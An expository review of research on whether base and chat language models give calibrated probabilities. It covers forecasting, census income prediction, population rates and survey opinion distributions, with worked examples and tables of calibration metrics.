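Some percentages appear in text much more often than others. Suppose 100 writers hold beliefs spread evenly over 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. Eighty of them round to "10%", and the other 20 write their exact figure, four for each value. The text then contains "10%" 84 times and "11%" four times. A base model that matched these frequencies would put 21 times as much probability on "10%" as on "11%", even though equal numbers of writers believed each. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, also used 10% and 11% to explain why they did not trust the token probabilities of percentages.

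Rounding a correct forecast to the nearest 10% does little harm to its Brier score, adding at most 0.0025 to the expected score. Rounding matters more for rare events. Writing 1% for a rate of 0.4% makes the rate, and any count calculated from it, 2.5 times the true value.

One remedy is to use all the numbers the model might have written. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, took the average of the candidate percentages, weighted by their token probabilities:

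P = Σ e^(wᵢ) Pᵢ / Σ e^(wᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a candidate percentage and wᵢ is the logarithm of its token's probability, so e^(wᵢ) is the probability. If a model puts 0.5 on "30", 0.3 on "40" and 0.2 on "60", the most likely answer is 30%, but the weighted average is 39%. The weighted standard deviation, about 11 points here, is a measure of uncertainty.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant for post-trained models that supplies "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so "1" counts as 0.15. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the digits 1, 2 and 3 give a weighted average of 0.22. This reduces clustering at round numbers, but the result can never be below 5% or above 95%, so the method is unsuitable for rare events.

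Soru and Marshall tested their weighted average as part of a larger system built on GPT-4o, a chat model. In February 2024 the system generated 150 possible events on 15 topics, and in October 2024 they checked which had happened. On the 72 events in the test set, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o on its own. This is weak evidence for the weighted average, because the system also used recent news, trend data and a statistical correction fitted to the other half of the events. They did not report how much each part contributed.

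Another problem is that a language model invented the events, which may make them unusually easy or hard to forecast. The only simple baseline in the comparison is a constant 50%. If a quarter of the events happened, always forecasting 25% would score 0.1875, almost as good as the whole system's score.

Written numbers also fail a basic consistency check. Pratt and colleagues asked PaLM 2 for the probability of 78 events, then reworded each as its opposite and asked again. They describe PaLM 2 only as a pre-trained model but prompted it with instructions, so it may not be a base model. The forecasts averaged 25% for the events and 60% for their opposites. These should add up to 100% but came to 86%, so the model leaned towards low numbers with both wordings. Subtracting the forecasts for the opposites from 1 gave a worse Brier score (0.181) than the direct forecasts (0.122). Most of the events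 did not happen, so the lean towards low numbers helped the direct forecasts and hurt the reversed ones. Asking the model for a rationale before the number raised its forecasts.

### Counting completions

In the remaining method, which Sune described, the model continues an opening N times and the event happens in k of the continuations. The estimate is k/N, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true share. If p is 10%, 100 continuations give a standard error of 3 percentage points. If p is 1%, 100 continuations will contain no example 37% of the time, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes about 10,000 continuations.

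When the answer is one token, the model has already computed its probability, so Sempere read it directly instead of estimating it more slowly by counting. Counting is useful when the outcome only emerges over a longer text, as in the stories that Sune proposed. But some of the stories will end before the bridge reopens or June arrives, and leaving them out repeats the assumption about the missing 88%. A base model's text may also drift away from human writing before the outcome is settled.

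The count also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely. A temperature of 0.01 raises each probability to the 100th power before rescaling. If "10" has a probability of 0.5 and "20" has 0.4, "10" becomes about five billion times as likely as "20". Pratt and colleagues averaged eight written forecasts generated at this temperature, partly to get a mixture of numbers when a model gave several of them substantial probability. In this example, all eight forecasts would almost certainly be the same.

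In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had a post-trained forecasting model answer each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures. The share of answers that matched the most common answer fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%. A probability based on the share of matching answers would therefore vary widely with the temperature.

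### When the prompt contains the right probability

Real events do not come with a known probability to compare against. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gets round this by using prompts that contain the information needed to calculate the correct probability. In one example, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour he draws. The correct probabilities are 49.7% for "blue" and 50.3% for "red". GPT-4o, a chat model, put 99.7% on "red".

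The full test had about 165,000 problems of this kind, 33,600 in other settings (such as lightning striking one tree in a mixed grove), and 4,500 about drawing a number from a range. Lovering and colleagues ran eight matched pairs of base and chat models, plus four OpenAI models available only in chat form. They told the chat models to produce tokens with probabilities that matched the numbers in the prompt. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, and compared the chat models with very simple rules.

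| | Marbles and other colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the larger group | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| A random split between 27/73 and 73/27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Always 100% on the larger group | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| The 12 chat models | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.62 |

No chat model did as well as the random split. On the word problems, none did better than always betting everything on the larger group.

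The order and names of the options often affected the models' answers more than the numbers did. GPT-4o mini tended to pick the first option and Llama 3.1 8B the second. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B put 69% on purple, although the correct figure is 34%. When the colours were swapped, it put 3% on white.

The base models failed differently. On the colour problems, they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, too little for the researchers to conclude much from how the models divided it between them. The number problems are more informative because the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. A perfectly calibrated model would have given its most likely number 23% on average, while the base models gave theirs 28% and the chat models 66%. Instruction tuning mostly taught the models to stay within the options,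 but it also made them concentrate probability on one option.

Base models' probabilities on the colour and word problems were also worse when one number in the prompt was much more common in ordinary text than the other (correlations of 0.46 to 0.71). Among chat models the pattern was mixed and often reversed. So a bias toward common numbers can distort a base model's forecast even when the model doesn't have to write a number itself.

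Lovering and colleagues assume that the probability of the next word should equal the chance described in the text. That is a reasonable standard for a model that simulates random events, but a model that fails it may still be able to do the arithmetic. A chat model that puts 99.7% on "red" may still write "about 50%" when asked for the chance. The study did not test this, because it measured only token probabilities. The failures do show that a token probability can be badly wrong even when the correct answer follows from two numbers in the same sentence.

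### The same model under different methods

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares several methods on four-option MMLU questions, using six matched pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In the first, the researchers read the probabilities of the four letters. In the second, P(True), they proposed each option in turn, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token for "true". In the third, the model wrote a percentage for each option. The table gives the average calibration error of the six models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

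| ECE on MMLU | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 0.06 (0.04–0.10) | 0.22 (0.11–0.42) |
| P(True) | 0.10 (0.02–0.19) | 0.29 (0.11–0.65) |
| Written percentage | 0.39 (0.17–0.52) | 0.61 (0.41–0.71) |

Only one option in four is correct, so a model that wrote "95%" beside every option would have an ECE of 0.70. Some of the chat models came close to this. The base models were better calibrated than their chat versions under every method, but the method mattered even more. On average, a base model's written percentages were much worse calibrated than a chat model's letter probabilities.

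We would expect this kind of gap if Sune is right that a written percentage only imitates the people who write percentages. However, the letters' advantage may not extend beyond exam questions. No single method was best for every base model. P(True) had half the error of the letters for Llama 3.1 70B (0.03 against 0.06) but almost three times their error for Llama 3.1 8B.

Chat models' confidence in an answer also depends on where it appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when it appeared as their own reply, by an average of 16 points with P(True) and 18 points with written percentages.

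Small changes to the prompt can decide which method looks best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probabilities of answers that five chat models had already given, varying the text that came before each answer. The probabilities averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Most of this change came from the instructions, which asked only for a short guess and so presumably made full-sentence replies less likely. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether the token probability or the model's written confidence was better calibrated. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same models, where it was statistically clear in 11 of the 20 combinations, compared with 19 for the chat versions.

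The results of comparing "token" and "verbal" confidence may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Cruz and colleagues compared lettered options with written numbers on questions about census incomes, where the correct answer is a frequency rather than a single correct option, as on an exam.

### Confidence that a model does not write down

Any of the four methods could miss information that a model has. Sarfati and colleagues looked for it in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by further training the post-trained Qwen3-8B on forecasting. The model reads a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with several news passages. It then writes an answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

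The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer as input and predicts whether the model's answer will turn out to be correct. They did not change the forecasting model. On test questions, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote. The written probabilities were close to calibrated below 50% and much too high above it. Answers the model put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% were right 44% of the time.

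This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem, because the probe and the written probability ranked answers equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe had also learned from thousands of resolved questions how often the model is right. A simple correction to the written probabilities that turned 93% into 70% and 75% into 44% might give much of the same improvement. Sarfati and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the written confidence of a model trained for calibration, and its error on mathematics problems was then slightly lower than the probe's.

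In GLM-4.5-Air, a larger post-trained model, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the written confidence did, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.691. The probe still did better after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning text gave away the answer or the probability. A simple correction of the written numbers could not close this gap, because it would leave their order unchanged. The model's activations therefore held information about which answers were likely to be right that its written confidence left out. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's remaining advantage in ranking was too small to distinguish from zero, though the probe was much better calibrated.

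Sarfati and colleagues tested how much a forecast depends on reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning passage, which forced a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family to answer immediately. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. The written confidence was also nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. On two sets of news questions unlike those in its training data, 64% and 56% of the answers matched. So most answers were fixed after the model had processed the question and any news passages, but before it began reasoning. The 8B model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news passages mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they did not.

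A poor written forecast therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information for a better one. Sarfati and colleagues probed only post-trained models, so the gap they found could come from the way post-training teaches a model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar gap in base models, with an average ECE of 0.06 when they read the answer letters and 0.39 when the models wrote percentages, but they used exam questions rather than forecasts. A probe on a base model's activations, trained and tested on future events, would show whether the model holds forecasting information that is missing from both its tokens and its written numbers.

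## How accurate are base and chat models on rates in a real population?

Exam questions have one right answer, but two 42-year-old nurses with the same schooling and hours can earn different amounts, so a calibrated model should give many such people a middling probability of earning more than $50,000. The census study by Cruz and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of base and chat models on questions like this, but it only tests models from 2024 or earlier.

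### The census study

Cruz and colleagues built five yes-or-no tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey of about 3.2 million US residents. The main task is to predict whether an employed person earns more than $50,000 a year. The others are to predict whether someone has a job, whether a young adult moved house in the past year, whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes, and whether a person under 65 with a low income has public health insurance.

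They tested 17 models with 2 to 141 billion parameters. Sixteen form eight matched pairs: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, two Mixtral models, Yi 34B and two sizes of Gemma. The seventeenth is GPT-4o mini, a chat model. They gave none of these models labelled examples. For comparison, they trained a conventional logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on 1.5 million other records.

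Each prompt on the income task first states that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents. Ten short lines then give the person's age, type of employer, schooling, marital status, occupation, place of birth, position in the household, weekly hours, sex and race. The prompt ends with the census question about total income in the past 12 months, the options "Below $50,000" and "Above $50,000" labelled A and B, and the word "Answer:".

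The researchers scored each person by dividing the probability the model gave the letter for "Above $50,000" by the total probability it gave the two answer letters, then averaging the results over both orders of the options. In a separate experiment, they asked the model for the probability that the person earns more than $50,000, as a number between 0 and 1. They started the answer with "0." and added the model's most probable next token twice, which gives an answer such as 0.35.

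### Two opposite errors

With lettered options, the base models' scores clustered around 50% regardless of the person. The chat models' scores were often close to 0% or 100%. XGBoost's scores were almost perfectly calibrated.

| Income task | AUC, letters | ECE, letters | ECE, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
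| Mixtral 8x7B, chat | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | |

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Cruz and colleagues also subtracted each model's accuracy from its average confidence, the probability it gave to its preferred answer. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was −0.07 for the base model and +0.22 for the chat model. Their accuracies were almost the same, 70% and 69%, so average confidence was about 63% for the base model and about 91% for the chat model. Post-training made the model much more confident without changing how it ranked people.

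The amount of evidence in the prompt had little effect on this pattern. The researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added two facts at a time until it had all ten. Place of birth and race are weak predictors of income, so a calibrated model's scores should start close together and spread out as facts are added. The standard deviation of the scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the chat model.

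Part of the base models' bunching may come from averaging over the two answer orders, which can make a bias toward one letter look like uncertainty about income. If a model puts 80% on the letter A whatever A stands for, it gives "above $50,000" a score of 80% when that is option A and 20% when it is option B, for an average of 50%.

### How a model can rank people well and misstate the rate

In an invented example, two models score 100 workers, 37 of whom earn more than $50,000, the same share as in the census data. Both models rank the workers in the same order.

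| Workers | Share who earn over $50,000 | Base-like score | Chat-like score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in low-paid jobs | 10% | 38% | 1% |
| 40 in middling jobs | 40% | 46% | 80% |
| 20 in well-paid jobs | 85% | 58% | 99% |
| Number of high earners implied | 37 | 45 | 52 |

Both models have an AUC of 0.81, the highest possible from knowing only the type of job. But their ECEs are 0.19 and 0.22, and adding up each model's scores to estimate the number of high earners gives 45 and 52, when the actual number is 37.

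An error in the overall level of a model's scores hurts accuracy especially when the scores are close together, because a small shift moves almost everyone across the 50% line. On the income task, the base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of 38%. Four of the eight base models were less accurate than answering "below $50,000" for everyone, which would have been right 63% of the time.

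A model can have a low ECE and still be poor at distinguishing people who have the outcome from those who don't. Since the true rate is 37%, a constant score of 50% has an ECE of 0.13, which is lower than that of any of the 17 models with lettered options. On the employment task, the base version of Gemma 2B had an almost perfect ECE of 0.01 but an AUC of only 0.63, compared with 0.91 for XGBoost.

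### Written numbers repaired the chat models

On the income task, GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 when its probabilities came from answer letters to 0.05 when it wrote a number. Its Brier score fell from 0.24 to 0.16. The first score was slightly worse than the 0.233 it would have got by always predicting 37%. Eight of the nine chat models improved on this task, all but Yi 34B. Among the base models, five improved and three got worse, including Mistral 7B, whose ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

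The comparison is clearer across all five tasks than on the income task alone. The table shows averages of the ECEs that Cruz and colleagues report for the eight matched pairs.

| Average ECE | Base, letters | Chat, letters | Base, written | Chat, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Employment | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Moved house | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
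| Commute | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Public insurance | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| All five | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When the models answered with letters, the base models were better calibrated than the chat models on four tasks and equally well calibrated on the fifth. But the chat models had the best calibration when they wrote a number, so the common claim that post-training ruins calibration holds here only for letter answers. Even with letters, the gap on the income task comes largely from the two Gemma models, whose chat versions predicted with high confidence that nearly everyone earned more than $50,000. Without them, the average gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02.

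The pattern is reversed on exam questions, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that written percentages were much worse calibrated than the probabilities models assign to answer letters, for both base and chat models. Written percentages may do better on population rates because post-training concentrates a model's probability on one answer. With lettered options, that probability is the forecast, so the forecast becomes extreme. When the model writes a number, the probability is concentrated on a token such as "3" or "35", and the forecast can still be moderate.

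When the models wrote their estimates as numbers, they ranked people slightly less accurately. Each model used only a few different numbers, so many people got the same estimate, and GPT-4o mini's AUC on the income task fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

Good calibration on one task did not carry over to others. GPT-4o mini's written numbers were accurate on income but had an ECE of 0.23 on employment and 0.22 on moving house. Each task had at least one well-calibrated model, but it was not always the same one, and identifying it required labelled data. Ranking performance also varied by task. On moving house, no model answering with letters had an AUC above 0.58, compared with 0.61 for logistic regression and 0.74 for XGBoost. Cruz and colleagues also found that calibration differed by race, and that the differences in the chat models' scores mostly disadvantaged Black people.

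### Ten national datasets

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* uses ten US datasets to test models on population rates, whereas the census study scored predictions about individuals. The datasets cover subjects such as health, drug use, household finances, occupations, degrees and arrests. Each of the 169 tasks concerns an outcome within groups, such as marijuana use by age. Of these tasks, 75 define the groups by a single characteristic. The other 94, all with yes-or-no outcomes, combine two to five characteristics, such as age, education and sex.

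The researchers asked each question in two ways. In the first, they asked about a typical member of the group ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and averaged the model's probabilities for the lettered answers over the possible answer orders. In the second, they asked for the probability directly and offered 22 lettered answers, from 0% through five-point ranges to 100%. They took the midpoint of the range the model gave the highest probability as its estimate.

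The score runs from 0 to 100. A model gets 100 if its answers are as close to the survey's rates as sampling error allows, and 0 if they are no closer than an uninformed guess. For the harder tasks, the uninformed guess is 0%, 50% or 100% for every group, whichever is closest to the truth. That guess is hard to beat when the outcome is rare. If 10% of every group has used cocaine, guessing 0% is off by only 10 points, so a model that answers 25% scores 0, while one that answers 6% scores 60.

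The main results are for chat models. When the question described a person, the best averages among the open models were 22 on the one-characteristic tasks and 17 on the harder tasks. As in the census study, chat models did better when the question asked for the probability, and the best averages rose to 41 and 33.

GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks. But always answering with the true national rate, unadjusted for age, sex or anything else, scored 46 on those tasks, and measuring from that level would bring every model's score close to 0. This constant answer has an advantage because it uses a true figure that the models have to recall, but the comparison is still fair for users, who can often look up a national rate in a published table. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 tasks about health insurance, cigarettes and marijuana, and scored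 zero on all of them again with web access. Results for survey data on attitudes are similar. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), language models were more accurate than a baseline without demographic information in only 7 of 164 combinations.

The relevant test for base models compared the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on the 94 harder tasks. All scored poorly. Overall, each chat version did as well as its base version or better, usually because it scored above zero on tasks where the base model scored zero. The DeepSeek and Gemma chat versions did worse than their base versions on some tasks.

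This seems to contradict the census study, where base models had the lower calibration error with letters. The scoring may explain much of the difference. If base models answer about 50% to everything, as they did on the census tasks, they cannot beat an uninformed guess of 50% and must score close to zero. The chat models' extreme answers can't score below zero, however wrong they are. Answering 0% for every group, or 100% for every group, would earn nothing, but a model whose answers vary widely can earn points on tasks where it gives high answers for groups with high rates and low answers for groups with low rates.

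The same paper includes a small test of the log-loss argument. If text with the right frequencies teaches a model those frequencies, further training on such text should improve its estimates. The researchers sampled real people from two of the surveys, 2,500 from each, and had a chat model write a short life story about each person, including facts such as whether they had ever used heroin. They then trained the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these stories with log loss.

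On the drug survey, when asked for a probability, Llama improved on only 6 of 10 one-characteristic tasks and Mistral on only 3. Neither improved on any of the 33 harder tasks. The test is too small to refute the argument for pretraining. A habit that 2% of people report would appear in about 50 of the 2,500 stories, and very few of those would be about, say, college-educated women over 50. But the test does show that a model can reduce its loss on accurate stories about individuals without becoming able to state the rates in them.

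### What a model's estimate is worth in real data

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how useful an estimate is by how many real records would do as well, which is more informative than a score out of 100. They computed 178 statistics from Glassdoor job advertisements, PitchBook data on company finances, and the national health survey NHANES. Many describe narrow groups. One, for example, is the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers chose the groups at random so that few of the exact figures were likely to have appeared in training text.

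Most of these quantities are averages, such as a salary or a cholesterol level, and only some are rates. The models had to give a probability distribution for each true value, which shows how sure they were. The baseline was an estimate from five records drawn at random from the group. This is a weak baseline, because if 37% of a group has some property, the share found among five people has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

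All six models were post-trained: two versions of Llama, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, o3-mini and o4-mini. Most had average errors at least as large as those of the five-record estimate, and some did significantly worse. Even o4-mini, one of the best, was much more accurate on some subjects than on others.

| How often o4-mini helped | Glassdoor | PitchBook | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimate beat 5 records | 37% | 51% | 74% |
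| Its estimate beat 30 records | 9% | 51% | 38% |
| Its estimate combined with 5 records beat 5 records alone | 71% | 70% | 70% |

Extra records made no difference on PitchBook, probably because a few enormous companies dominate the averages, which makes even 30 records unreliable. The most encouraging results are in the last row, where adding the model's estimate to a handful of real records improved the result about 70% of the time. This was true even on Glassdoor, where the model's estimate alone was usually worse than the records. With 30 records, adding the estimate still helped 70% of the time on Glassdoor, but only half the time on NHANES.

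The models also tended to overestimate. In all three domains, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than a quarter of the time. Changing the temperature, the system prompt or how the models were asked for a distribution made little difference. Renda and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show whether the overestimation comes from pretraining or post-training.

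### What newer models have changed

Later work has also found that models rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, though its evidence on whether chat models are overconfident is more mixed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the census study's software to test four post-trained models on 31 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport, using lettered options. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.71 and 0.17.

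On many datasets, Ren and colleagues found scores that were either too high or too low across the whole range, whereas overconfidence would make them too high near 1 and too low near 0. The scores were higher for people more likely to have a property, but they didn't match how common the property was. This is more worrying than overconfidence, which a change of temperature might fix, because a user would hope to get population rates from pretraining.

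Newer studies also find that models get overall levels wrong. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares 28,800 simulated answers from four models, presumably chat models, with national health data. The simulated patients were too depressed in every demographic group the researchers could check, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities for the race of Florida voters were still overconfident, with an ECE of 0.16. A simple classifier trained on labels from a language model reduced this to 0.03. Despite this better calibration for individual voters, the ranges calculated from the classifier contained the true value for only five of 12 racial gaps in turnout and income, and for none of six in party registration.

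The newest chat models in these tests may err in the opposite direction from those of 2024. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted how satisfied survey respondents were with their lives. Their predictions varied much less than the real answers but largely preserved the pattern across income groups. Three of the six ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made their predictions worse. The models also wrote down a rating instead of choosing between two letters, and this may explain more of the difference from 2024 than their age does.

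Fresh comparisons of matched pairs are rarer and mostly concern other tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far a model's repeated answers fall from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The chat version was further from the target in all three families tested, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. OLMo-2, whose developers released a model from every stage of training, shows where the damage occurs:

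| OLMo-2 after | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.44 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused some of the harm here, although the Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on trivia was better calibrated after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training. Training on log loss is therefore not enough to preserve the spread of a model's answers, perhaps because example answers written for an assistant are less varied than ordinary text.

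Post-training doesn't always hurt calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight matched pairs of base and post-trained models at sorting requests by their purpose. After post-training, calibration was worse in five pairs and better in three, and for Qwen2.5 7B the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Each request has a right answer, so the result bears only indirectly on population rates, but it suggests that one model family's result may not hold for others. The newest base model in the population-data tests described here is Gemma 3 27B, from 2025.

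### Is the base model still needed?

For someone who wants a single rate, the evidence mostly supports the view that a better chat model or a small sample of real data makes the base model unnecessary. Chat models that wrote their estimates as numbers were better calibrated on the census tasks than base models under either method, and they are easier to prompt. Larger and newer chat models did better on the national datasets, but not well enough to replace a published table.

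A small random sample is an even harder baseline to beat. If the true rate is 37%, a random sample of 14 people has a standard error of about 13 points, the same size as the error from answering 50%. A sample of 100 reduces it to about 5 points. Few of the models in these studies reliably get within 5 points of an unfamiliar rate.

Ranking is the models' one clear strength, but a model built for tables can do it better with only a few labelled examples. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared post-trained language models given no examples with TabPFN-3 Plus, a tabular model given 16. Across 32 real datasets, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 14B had an average AUC of about 0.71, and TabPFN-3 Plus had 0.75.

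*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) measured how much data a conventional model needs to overtake a language model. In the study, 126 students tested two small chat models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on 18 business datasets. Conventional models overtook the best language-model setup within the available data in 86% of comparisons. When the crossover fell within the range of the data, it came at a median of about 6% of the training set. On tasks that involved predicting a quantity, GPT-4.1 nano's typical error was worse than that of always guessing the average. Ding recommends collecting a few hundred labels and training a model based on decision trees, though larger chat models would presumably take more data to overtake.

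A sample can also correct the language model's scores while keeping their order. In the example of the 100 workers, multiplying the log odds of the base-like scores by 4.8 and adding 0.17 turns 38%, 46% and 58% into 10%, 35% and 85%. The implied number of high earners falls from 45 to 35, close to the true 37. Only these two numbers, 4.8 and 0.17, have to be estimated from the data, so a modest sample is enough. The correction also spreads out the bunching that made the base model's scores look useless. It can be applied to chat models too, but when their scores pile up at 0 and 1, differences between people can become too small to recover.

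A model's estimate would be most valuable where no labels exist, such as for a population nobody has surveyed, but there no one can check it. Testing the model on related questions is of limited help. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o mini predict different columns of the same table, the choice of table explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, so the model's performance on one question about a population was a poor guide to its performance on another. They also found that a model that gave nearly everyone the same score usually ranked them badly, so scores on unlabelled people can help identify poor ranking, but they don't show whether the rate is 20% or 40%.

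Base models seem better suited than chat models to simulating a varied population, as opposed to giving a single figure. In sampling experiments on matched pairs of base and chat models, the base models kept more of the target distribution's spread, while the chat models could describe a distribution yet fail to sample from it.

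## Which kind of model better reproduces the spread of human opinion?

Researchers usually study this question with opinion surveys, which already record how people's answers divide. They get a comparable distribution from a model in two ways. In emulation, the model answers as individual people, and researchers build the distribution from many answers. In estimation, the model states the distribution directly, for example by writing a percentage beside each option. The evidence mostly favours base models for emulation and chat models for estimation, but the base models' lead partly reflects how poorly chat models emulate people.

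### Votes from first-person backstories

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) made emulation popular with an experiment on GPT-3, then a base model. The researchers turned each respondent's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into a short first-person text. The text gave facts such as race, sex, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and broke off after words like "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names.

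Across respondents, the correlation between GPT-3's choice and the person's reported vote was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, even though GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election. The method failed for independents who leaned towards neither party. For them, the correlation was never above about 0.4, and it was close to zero in 2020.

That failure suggests that the high correlations reflect GPT-3's knowledge of what party labels imply, which is useful but not difficult to learn. Most of the backstories mentioned a party, and anyone who knows that a person is a strong Republican can guess the vote. A vote between two candidates is also a weak test of whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion, because it has no middle options for the model to miss.

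### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

With four ordered options, researchers need a measure of how far a model's distribution is from the real one. Suppose a survey asks how big a problem inequality is, and compare three forecasts with what people answered:

| | Very big | Fairly big | Small | None | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
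| Forecast A | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Everyone gives the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For forecast A, the differences are 20, 20, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 50, so the distance is 0.25.

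Wasserstein distance also depends on how many steps each answer has to move. It is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, added up from the left. The running totals are 40, 70 and 90 for people and 20, 70 and 95 for forecast A. The gaps are 20, 0 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.25. The maximum with four options is 3.

Forecast A's mistakes are all between neighbouring options, so it does twice as well as the uniform guess on Wasserstein distance, but it does worse on total variation. A model can therefore be roughly right about where opinion lies and still score worse than a guess that contains no information.

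### Base models against models trained on human feedback

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. Four were base models, and five had further training on human feedback. The paper compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters with the distribution of people's answers. It divided the Wasserstein distance between the two by its maximum possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

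All nine models were further from the American public than any of the 60 demographic groups in the survey, and OpenAI's tuned models were the furthest. For example, the base models scored between 0.792 and 0.822 for similarity to the answers of political moderates, while OpenAI's four tuned models scored between 0.705 and 0.763. AI21's tuned model scored 0.804, about the same as the base models, so training on human feedback does not always move a model further from public opinion.

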